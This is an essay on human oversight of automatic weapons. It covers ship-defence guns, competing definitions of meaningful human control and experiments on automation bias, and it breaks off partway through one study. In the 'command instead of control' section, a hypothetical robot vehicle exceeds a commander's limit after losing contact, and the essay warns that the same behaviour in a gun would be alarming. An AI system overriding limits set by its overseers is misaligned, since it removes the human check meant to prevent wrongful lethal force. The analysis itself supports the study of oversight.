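An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, argues that talk of a "loop" wrongly implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. It holds that people exercise judgement when they authorise a weapon's use. This is a good reason to take activation seriously, but a commander who activates a gun at noon may not foresee the ferry that enters the area at one o'clock. The authorisation therefore has to expire or narrow when its assumptions fail. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires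 the weapons it covers to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or obtain further input from the operator.

### The case for automatic response

Close-in ship defence is the clearest case for automatic fire. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has a range of a couple of miles, and some attacking missiles travel at half a mile to one mile per second, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in about two to four seconds. The navy built these weapons to respond faster than humans can, according to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025). GulfLINK, the US military's Gulf War information site, describes how Phalanx automates the whole sequence from search and threat evaluation to firing and cease-fire. Watts and Bode list reported response times of three to six seconds for several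 comparable systems, not including any time for a person to think.

Defence against rockets and mortars is similar. Germany developed MANTIS to protect its bases in Afghanistan, and the US Navy's gun has a land-based version for the same task. Few harmless objects fly like a mortar shell, and a shell carries nobody, so p is high and F is low. The same gun needs different rules against aircraft, because a wrongful shot could kill everyone aboard. Small drones fall between these two cases. A hobbyist's drone carries nobody, but it may look like an armed one, and debris or stray rounds can hurt people below.

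Mass attacks strengthen the argument against waiting for a human decision, since even a competent officer can fall behind when ten targets arrive together. But one decision can cover a group. The US directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular flight of aircraft. Approving all ten rockets together in five seconds would leave 15 of the crew's 20 seconds for the response. However, a wrong approval could also cover a friendly aircraft flying close to the group.

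Jamming can cut the link to a remote operator, so that the weapon can only hold fire or fire unsupervised. This matters less for a gun whose crew is on the same ship or base. A US directive exempts certain operator-supervised defensive weapons from a special senior review if they engage objects rather than people. The exemption covers weapons that protect crewed ships and staffed installations from "time-critical or saturation attacks", among others. Supervision under the directive means that an operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If jamming removes that ability, the weapon loses the safeguard that justifies its exemption.

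The Phalanx gun has been involved in accidents in both automatic and manual mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett malfunctioned in automatic mode while defending the battleship USS Missouri, according to Watts and Bode. In 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri locked onto and destroyed a US aircraft that was towing a practice target. A review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire too soon. Two accidents are too few to show which mode is safer, but the second shows that requiring a human order to fire doesn't always prevent an accident.

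### Who sets the pace

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent scarcity of time from scarcity that an organisation induces. The speed argument against waiting for a human assumes that the scarcity is inherent to the threat. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, whatever the defender prefers. But a headquarters that tells its staff to approve targets as fast as software produces them is causing the shortage of time itself.

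One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the defender slowed down. A missile would still arrive, but a building on a target list would usually still be there the next day. For the building, d is near zero, so the right side of the review condition contains little besides the reviewer's mistakes and the cost of staff. An organisation that finds the staff too expensive can give that as its reason for skipping review, but it can't claim that the need for speed forced the decision.

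Defenders also influence how much time they have against an inherently fast threat. In DSIAC's *Up Close and Personal*, an industry representative says that adding the SeaRAM missile launcher to US destroyers gives crews "a little bit more time" against difficult threats. A port that detects the boat at three kilometres instead of 500 metres gains more than three minutes. The people who buy and place the sensors influence this detection range, which the officer on duty can't change during an attack.

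Faster software may not give officers more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues point out that verifying an AI system's warning can use up the time the system saves. If software saved a minute but officers needed 90 seconds to check its opaque result, they would have 30 seconds less to decide. They could skip the check, but then they might act on one of the rare errors that made it necessary.

When two sides compete, each may have to respond quickly because the other has sped up, so the pace they create together is a real constraint on both. This is a reason to use automation on a ship already under attack, but also a reason to seek agreements that slow the competition.

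Statements about the pace of war often concern delays other than the time an operator takes to decide. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that war was changing faster than "the process to support it" when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo speeds up equipment approvals but doesn't change the rules for using the equipment in operations. Months of procurement delay don't show that an operator lacks ten seconds to decide before firing.

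### Adversaries who know the rule

An attacker can change p. The US directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons. If false signals reduced the share of true alarms in the raid from 95 to 50 percent, review would beat automatic fire once a wrongful shot was more than 0.71 times as bad as a missed threat. At 95 percent, the threshold is 13.5 times. The attacker may also want to cause wrongful shots, either to empty the defender's magazines or to provoke an incident with a third country. This is easier to plan when a known signal is certain to trigger a response.

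An attacker can also exploit a rule that always requires consent, by launching more missiles than one officer can review or by jamming the link between the officer and the weapon. Neither rule is safe just because its owner can predict how it will operate. Limits on the number of automatic shots and on how long permission lasts would at least restrict what an attacker could gain by deceiving the system, although a large enough real attack could use up the permitted shots.

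### Workload, values and duties

The formula treats r and a as fixed, but they may depend on the alarms a reviewer has already seen. A reviewer who has seen a hundred true alarms in a row may approve the next one without checking it, and one whose alarms are nearly all false may dismiss a real attack. A high volume of alarms also raises d by creating a queue and lowers r by hurrying the checks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists reviewer skill, queueing delay and correlated errors among the complications that its rule omits. Correlated errors matter especially in fused systems, because if the reviewer sees the same misleading picture as the software, r will be lowest for the false alarms that several sensors wrongly support.

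Organisations may not collect the data needed to estimate these quantities. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring, nobody could tell whether r was 0.9 or 0.3.

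Measuring F and M on one scale is also a moral choice. In the port, F may stand for a fisherman's death and M for a damaged terminal, and people can reasonably deny that any number of damaged terminals is as bad as a death. The port's managers choose the ratio, and the fisherman who could be killed by a wrongful shot has no say in it.

A commander may also have a duty to verify a target even when firing at once has the lower expected loss. Amoroso and colleagues treat the time spent verifying a nuclear warning as an ethical requirement and a way to respect the law on when states may use force.

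## The arguments about meaningful human control

The duty to verify a target before firing is part of a wider demand that people keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Campaigners introduced the phrase, and lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have since defined it in conflicting ways. By some definitions, an automatic gun can be under meaningful control, and an officer who approves every recommendation a system makes does not have meaningful control over it.

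### How the phrase developed

*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, contains an early use of the term "meaningful human control". The group was responding to two inconsistent statements of UK policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor readings, or on shared information, without asking a person. The ministry considered this legal if the controlling software properly assessed the rules of war.

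Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator and the planners need to know the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there. A person must start the attack by a positive act, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. A later briefing (Article 36, 2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

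Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without any clear awareness of the situation, does not control the weapon in substance. They list four things that increase control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with some possibility of intervention; and accountability. They regard how much of each is enough as a political choice.

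They also require control at the tactical level, where someone must apply the law to a particular attack. A general's order for a campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But the law does not limit how far apart, in space or time, the targets of a single attack may be. If the ten rockets in a salvo are targets of one attack, one approval covers them all. If all the hostile boats along a hundred kilometres of coast also count as targets of one attack, a single approval at dusk could cover the whole night.

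As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three things that speakers might want people to control: the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack. Diplomats have since moved to other wording, but the disagreement about what people should control remains.

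DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, compares four definitions of meaningful human control in *The End of the Loop* and adds his own. The four come from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Definition | What people must know or do | Must someone be able to intervene? |
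|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Know the target area fully, notice changes since planning, and have time to deliberate | Yes, by rapidly stopping the attack |
| CNAS, 2015 | Make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to act lawfully and proper training on a tested weapon | No |
| Article 36, 2016 | Have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context, and be accountable | Yes, in time |
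| ICRC, 2017 | Understand the weapon and its surroundings, and limit its tasks, targets, area and duration | Yes |
| DiNapoli, 2026 | Be able to understand and shape the system's outcomes | No |

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode does not meet ICRAC's definition because nobody has time to deliberate. It could meet the CNAS definition if a trained crew switched it on for good reasons. DiNapoli argues that requiring people to be able to intervene conflicts with what states already do. In his view, people can exert control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another. More testing can't always make up for less supervision, because engineers can't learn from tests which boats will be in a harbour on a given night. The ICRC has doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for its absence when the weapon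 selects a target.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They derived two conditions from this theory. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that one can follow the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the outcome's moral significance.

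Neither condition refers to a human in the loop or to pressing a button. An officer at a coastal command post, for example, might review fused tracks from ten at night until six in the morning and approve all 120 that the software presents, one every four minutes. Each track comes with a symbol, a risk level and a recommendation, and each approval marks the contact as hostile and releases it to the gun crews.

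Contact 87 is a fishing boat with nets on its deck, which indicate that the crew are civilians. One test of tracking is whether the nets could have changed the outcome. If the classifier recognises the nets and lowers the risk level, the system tracks the crew's civilian status as a reason, although the officer has contributed nothing. If the classifier misses the nets but an attentive officer would see them on the camera and refuse, the system tracks that reason through him. The actual officer goes by the risk level alone, so tracking fails if the classifier misses the nets.

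Tracing requires someone who understands both the machine and what is at stake. The officer knows what it means to fire on a fishing crew, but he may not know how often the software marks fishing boats as hostile. An engineer may know that rate but not who fishes in the area at night. If the commander who set the threshold knows both, the outcome can be traced to the commander, and the officer's approval makes no difference to tracing. If nobody knows both, the outcome can't be traced to anyone, even if many people approved the system.

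The answers can also change during a shift. At ten at night the officer may compare every track with the camera image, but by four in the morning he may be pressing the key without checking. An automatic gun that fires only at objects flying like mortar shells, over an area closed to aircraft, might still meet both conditions all night.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven nevertheless expect autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition. They argue that such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to all the morally relevant features of their surroundings. This argument applies better to systems operating in a crowded harbour than to those intercepting incoming shells. Wood (2026) objects that the condition is too demanding for any tool. He imagines a smart thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, on a day when a colleague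 who falls ill in the cold comes to visit. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, yet Wood holds that he still controls it and has merely been careless.

The conclusion depends largely on what counts as part of the system. If the owner does, then he and the thermostat together failed to respond to a reason he had, which is the kind of failure tracking is meant to detect. An organisation that wants to spare fishing boats needs to find such failures whether or not it calls them a loss of control.

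### The argument from legal judgement

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and to take precautions such as verifying the target. The argument for meaningful human control assumes that these duties fall on people. Roff and Moyes cite Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An opponent can accept this but object that the phrase does not specify how long before impact the person must decide. In reply, Roff and Moyes infer from the text that the drafters wanted people to judge each attack individually.

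The next premise is that applying these duties takes a judgement about context that no list of target features can replace. Article 36 observes that nobody can state in general where civilian harm becomes excessive. Suchman's *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* contrasts algorithmic rules with military rules, which always need interpretation. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, an April 2026 post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, gives the example of a civilian who joins the fighting. Such a person loses protection only while taking part, and so can be a lawful target at noon and protected again an hour later.

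However, some surroundings leave very little to interpret. The British doctrine note described some autonomous operation as "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to tell apart and there is little clutter. A mortar shell, for example, has no civilian status to lose or regain. Defenders of the premise can reply that a person still has to judge that the surroundings are of this kind and will stay so. Article 36 notes that the usual legal case for ship-mounted anti-missile guns rests on this kind of human judgment, because the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long they work.

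The argument also assumes that software cannot supply the judgement. The doctrine note treated this as a technical gap that artificial intelligence would probably close in less than 15 years, a period that ends in 2026. Article 36 replies that, however capable the software becomes, the law draws its force from people who could break the rules but choose to comply, and who develop the rules by arguing over them. On this view, having machines apply the law would change its nature. This is a serious reason to keep people involved in targeting generally, but a weaker reason to demand their consent to every shot, since the law has survived decades of automatic ship defence.

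The argument is therefore strongest when a target's status can change or is hard to determine, as with a small boat or a person carrying something, and weakest when the target is an incoming missile.

### The argument from responsibility

When force wrongly kills someone, a person should have to answer for it, because an attack is a deliberate act, unlike an accident for which nobody is to blame. Roff and Moyes add that accountability also works in advance, because people take more care when they expect to face consequences.

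The argument then assumes that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. The law partly reflects this, since a commander is liable for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes only if he had effective control over them. Legislators could instead impose strict liability, which requires no fault, or punish dereliction of duty. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines, whose handlers can be at fault for poor training or care. Roff and Moyes accept such rules as a possible supplement. Strict liability would get victims compensated and encourage caution, but it would not show that the person who paid had done wrong.

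The remaining premise is that if no person decides on the attack, nobody has the necessary control. Critics call the result an accountability gap. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, deny that this gap exists, because people always decide to deploy the weapon and a chain of responsibility leads to that decision. They are right that there will be people to question, but a complete chain may not include anyone who could have foreseen the death of a particular fisherman. For example, a contractor might have chosen the training images, an engineer set the threshold and a commander drawn the boundary, each acting reasonably.

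This argument supports having an identifiable person with enough knowledge and authority to answer for the attack. A commander who switches on a gun for one hour in a closed area may be such a person, so the argument alone does not show that each shot needs consent. It also counts against asking for consent from an officer who cannot know what he is approving.

### The argument from dignity

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) warns that autonomous weapons would have a power over life and death "previously reserved for humans". The dignity argument for keeping that power with humans starts from the claim that if nobody recognises that a human life is at stake when a person is killed, the victim suffers a wrong beyond the death itself.

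Artillery crews rarely know whom they will hit, and few people think that every shell wrongs its victims in this additional way. A defender can answer that the gun crew at least chose that place and moment, so somebody considered the possible deaths. The further claim that machines cannot recognise the value of a life is less controversial, at least for present systems.

Wood accepts that machines lack agency and uses this to reject the argument's last step, the claim that an autonomous weapon decides to kill. He reasons that a machine cannot decide anything, so the decision belongs to the person who set the targets and the area. The argument can be restated without that claim, as an objection that nobody considered the death of the particular person killed. Whether that is true depends on how specific the human decision was. A commander who orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle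 in one grid square tonight has considered much more than one who activates a system for a month. The restated objection also applies to the officer who approved 120 tracks without looking at them.

Unlike the arguments from law and responsibility, this one would still apply if the machine made no mistakes and a commander accepted full responsibility. But it depends on an intuition about what people owe to those they kill, so someone who lacks that intuition has little reason to agree.

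### Which arguments apply to alerts

The legal duties described above govern attacks, and raising an alert is not an attack. They become relevant when someone uses the alert to verify a target, because a wrong label on a track can then affect a legal judgement. Designers can address this by showing the officer the evidence behind the label, without requiring approval each time the software assigns one.

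The dignity argument concerns only force against people, so it does not apply to an alarm on an operator's screen or to a gun that shoots down an uncrewed rocket.

The argument from responsibility applies more widely, because a false alert can send armed police to a stranger's door or lead a neighbouring state to mobilise, and somebody should answer for that. The person who set the threshold can answer for internal steps, provided they know the false-alarm rate and can change the setting. Alerts that go outside the organisation are better candidates for case-by-case human approval, because their effects depend on what else is happening that day.

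### Approval without judgement

Villar argues that requiring human consent can make matters worse if the person consents without exercising any judgment. The argument starts from a dispute in February 2026, when the US company Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its AI models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar writes that the refusal may have ethical value, but that it suggests the main safeguard is a person who authorises the attack.

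Her argument concerns decision support systems like those that have spread in Gaza and Ukraine. Such a system searches satellite images, sensor readings and phone signals for patterns, picks out features it was trained to treat as relevant, and presents as targets the people or objects that share them. By then the information has lost the context that a legal assessment needs. The operator can accept or reject a target but cannot work out why it is lawful. The public sees a person in the loop and assumes someone has taken due care, so the approval lends legitimacy to a decision that no person really made.

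Villar does not object to software that gathers and displays information and leaves people to identify the targets. This distinction is useful for fused warning systems, where the same screen can show either an unlabelled radar track with a live image or a red symbol marked "hostile". But her conclusion is too strong for some cases, because an officer who receives a ready-made target can still regain the context if he has time, a camera of his own and a patrol that can go and look. She also says that armed forces turn to decision support as part of an effort to gain public acceptance, but she infers this motive without documenting it.

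The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, even when he had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. If the coastal guns sink contact 87, the log will show the officer's name beside the approval, but probably not who chose the classifier or who decided that one person could assess a track every four minutes.

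Roff and Moyes partly anticipate this. They place primary accountability on the person whose action most directly connects the information to the weapon, which would be the officer, but insist that it must also reach the organisations that produced the system. An inquiry could easily stop at the officer because his act is the simplest to find, but that would misapply their version of human control.

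### Control before the weapon is launched

Wood agrees that people must control weapons, and argues that they can do so before launch. He concludes that armed forces may use a weapon that no one can oversee or recall after launch, if other ethical and legal conditions are met. He adds that he is not arguing in favor of such weapons, and he excludes from his conclusion those that continue to learn in the field.

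He illustrates the method with an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The commander can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. The commander can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, require several sensors to agree, and turn off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks produce little signal. Each restriction rules out some possible outcomes, until those that remain are close to what the commander intends.

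Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", because a person chooses an end and uses the machine to reach it. Decision support can be "will-offloading" if the machine's recommendation comes first and the person defers to it. On this view, the officer at the coastal post may have less control than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon after careful planning. Wood also argues that requiring direct control over individual attacks is a disguised ban, which would forbid anti-missile defences that many states have used for decades. The two sides may disagree less than this suggests, since Wood quotes a later statement by Roff that the demand was never for direct physical control.

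Wood uses the word "meaningful" inconsistently. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his weapon and uses it negligently. Elsewhere he requires users to know a system well enough to foresee its results and restrict them, a standard the man firing into the air does not meet. If that standard is right, advance control, like any advance permission, lasts only as long as its assumptions hold. Wood replies that every weapon carries some risk that circumstances will change. That risk lasts a second or two for a bullet, but an hour for the anti-tank weapon in his example.

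### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. The term comes from Devitt, who used it in 2023 for instructions written in advance, modeled on a patient's directives about future medical care. In Hepworth and colleagues' version, machines would receive orders as subordinates do under mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission, and subordinates choose how to carry it out.

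Critics of requiring close human control give several reasons. A weapon that needs a constant link to its operator fails when the enemy jams the link. Close supervision also gives up the speed that armed forces buy autonomous systems for. And armies already assign responsibility through command, so accountability could rest on the rules and structure of the whole unit instead of on one person's power to intervene.

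A fictional scenario shows how this would work. A robot vehicle must take an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle asks for guidance, finds that it is out of contact, and takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when the message finally arrives.

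Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good initiative within the commander's intent, and for an ambulance it may be. The same behaviour would be alarming in a gun. Suppose an officer ordered the gun to consult him before firing outside a marked zone. If it fired anyway because the link was down and the general purpose was to protect the port, the limit would have failed in the circumstances for which he set it. Any such order has to state which limits the machine may exceed when it loses contact, and it is safest not to let the machine exceed any limit on lethal force.

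The scenario is an illustration, so it is not evidence that machines understand a commander's intent. The dispute is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with a power to intervene, while Wood and DiNapoli also count orders given in advance. The substantive disagreement is about accountability. Even if a unit accepts responsibility as a whole, there may be no individual who has to explain the decision to a victim's family.

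### If the machine is more accurate

Some people argue that requiring human consent could become wrong. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long suggested that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who act under fear and anger. Those laws also require attackers to take feasible precautions in their choice of weapons to limit civilian harm. If an available automatic system achieved the same military result and killed fewer civilians, using anything else would seem to breach that duty.

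Evidence that software outperforms an unaided person would not be enough to show that a human check causes deaths. The relevant comparison is with the same software plus a person who can refuse its recommendations. A person who can only reject recommendations cannot increase the number of wrongful shots. Under the review condition, such a check causes deaths only through late or mistaken refusals, so the claim is strongest for a battery defending a town against rockets and weakest for a strike on a building on a target list.

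Measuring accuracy also requires agreement on the right answer. Testers can count how often software confuses tanks with bulldozers, but they cannot score proportionality in the same way, because lawyers disagree about where the limit lies. Someone who accepts the dignity argument may still insist on a human decision even if more people die as a result. That position is coherent, but its defenders have to say how many more deaths they would accept and on whose behalf.

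### What a requirement has to specify

"Meaningful human control" does not tell an engineer what to build until someone fills in the details. For the gun on the quay, a complete requirement might read as follows:

- Who: a duty officer trained on this system, with a named commander who answers for its settings.
- At which step: before the gun fires at any craft that may have people aboard. The camera and loudspeakers need no consent.
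- With what information: a live image that has not passed through the classifier, the age of the readings behind the track, any disagreement between sensors, and how often similar alarms have been false.
- With how much time: at least 60 seconds. If the gun has to fire before a boat at 25 knots comes within 300 metres, the request must reach the officer while the boat is still about 1,070 metres away. A port that first detects boats at 500 metres can give him only 16 seconds, so it needs better sensors or a different response.
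- With what power to refuse: the gun stays silent if he says no or says nothing, and he suffers no penalty for refusing in good faith.

The port can check the last item against its own records. If 92 percent of alarms are false and the officer has approved all of them, either he does not feel free to refuse or he is not checking them.

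## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

An officer's refusals are hard to judge on a real watch because nobody may ever learn which alarms were false. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the machine is wrong and counts how often people go along with it. These experiments are the main source of estimates for r and a, the shares of false and true alarms that a reviewer rejects. Their results vary widely. In one study, people followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and in another they gave way to a machine's random objections about two times in three. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the participants could see and how the researchers counted.

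### Early flight and command studies

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Students performed a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to events, and some had a computer that also monitored the gauges. The computer was usually right, but a few times it failed to announce an event, and a few other times it recommended a response that the gauges contradicted. The gauges were always correct and in view.

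Students who had the computer's help missed about 40 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students who watched the gauges without help missed about 3 percent of the same events. These misses are called errors of omission. Students with the computer also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time.

The omission result matters most for a port that adds automatic alarms to a radar watch, since its operators may stop noticing boats they would once have spotted themselves. But the comparison covers only events on which the computer failed, so an aid can still be worth having if it catches more events than it causes people to miss.

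Mary Cummings extended the concern to air traffic control and military command in a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support. She argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse. She mainly argues about how to design such systems, so she gives no error rate to compare with the one from the flight experiment.

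### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Many early experiments had few participants, most of them American, and rarely used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. Participants identified the aircraft by features such as the shape of the wing tips, and the researchers had obscured some of these features.

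After about eight in nine answers, participants received a recommendation and could keep their answer or switch. In the remaining cases, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right or wrong, so it was wrong about half the time regardless of the description.

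Participants switched after 23 percent of recommendations. They switched more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm when both were well tested, but more often for the algorithm when both were still in testing. People who got every practice image right switched after 18 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

The article's main claim is that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn more about it. Horowitz and Kahn reasoned that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background, B, which runs from 0 to 1, and fitted a curve to the answers that followed advice from the algorithm:

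log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

The constant also absorbs the other variables in the model. The fitted probability of switching rises from 20 percent to a peak of 25 percent, then falls to 16 percent.

The data support the rise in switching better than the fall. The formula peaks at B = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them more background went with more switching. The 16 percent at the far end corresponds to an index of about 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where the formula gives about 19 percent, close to where the curve began. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the sample included very few real experts. In the raw data, the switching rate peaks earlier, near the average level of background, then declines and levels off.

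The measure counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so switching isn't the same as over-reliance either. The share of switches that were corrections shows more directly whether people used advice well. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, corrections made up about half of the relevant switches prompted by an algorithm when AI background was low, and nearly 70 percent when it was high. This suggests that people with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so those people may have differed in other ways.

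The task was also hard enough that accepting the machine's advice is not clear evidence of bias. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice images correctly, when guessing would yield 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to accept a recommendation from a source described as well tested. The advice was no better than a coin toss, so people who accepted it were over-relying on it, but they had no way to know this.

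### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

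The researchers measured mistakes using only the easier images, where participants could check the AI's advice against a printed guide to the aircraft. They recorded automation bias when someone switched their answer to follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion when someone failed to follow correct advice. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 percent of the analysed trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials.

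The paper also gives figures of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, which differ from the first pair mostly because the denominator is different. The higher pair comes from a statistical model restricted to trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The lower pair appears to divide by all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and the error was impossible. The numbers of trials fit this reading. With 702 civilians, five easier images each and AI advice four times in nine, the expected number is 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is 524, and the paper reports 516.

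| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| The same, if half of the trials had wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
| Model estimate for trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Recorded as not following correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| The same, if half of the trials had correct advice | 90% | 89% |

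The higher figures are the useful ones for a port that wants to know how often an officer will act on a wrong label. Even these may be too low, because they seem to include trials in which the wrong advice matched the participant's own wrong answer. Participants in those trials had no different answer to switch to, so the trials count as ones without the error.

The same reading casts doubt on the 45 percent figure for aversion. If about half the advice was correct, people failed to "follow" the correct advice roughly nine times in ten. That would be an extraordinary rate of distrust, but participants who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch, so the figure seems to include many people who agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues describe a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but these totals contain too many trials for them to have applied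 it. Their conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore unsafe. They do caution that someone who doesn't switch may simply be confident in the first answer.

The paper's figures for switching in general are also inconsistent. Its tables of descriptive statistics give 23 percent for civilians and 14 percent for cadets, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched roughly 40 percent less than civilians by either measure, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

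The adviser's description also affected how often cadets switched. They did so in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while civilians' rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be desirable if the descriptions were accurate, but in the experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often. An officer who relies on a system's reputation is less likely to follow the mistakes of an openly experimental system, but more likely to follow those of a system that was tested in conditions unlike those where it is used.

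It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that their training in warfare and AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the statistical model. The cadets also identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. But the model doesn't adjust for nationality, and the cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians were young people from nine countries.

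The civilians took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made conversational AI familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hadn't changed. The images were the same, but people's expectations of an adviser called "AI" may have changed a good deal. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

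The design also excludes errors of omission. Everyone gave an answer about every aircraft, so nobody could overlook one because the AI gave no alert. In the 1999 flight experiment, this was the error on which people with a computer differed from people without one.

### Advice on whether to kill

People deferred far more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The first experiment had 135 university students, and the second had 423 American adults who took part online. Participants acted as operators of an armed drone and saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously.

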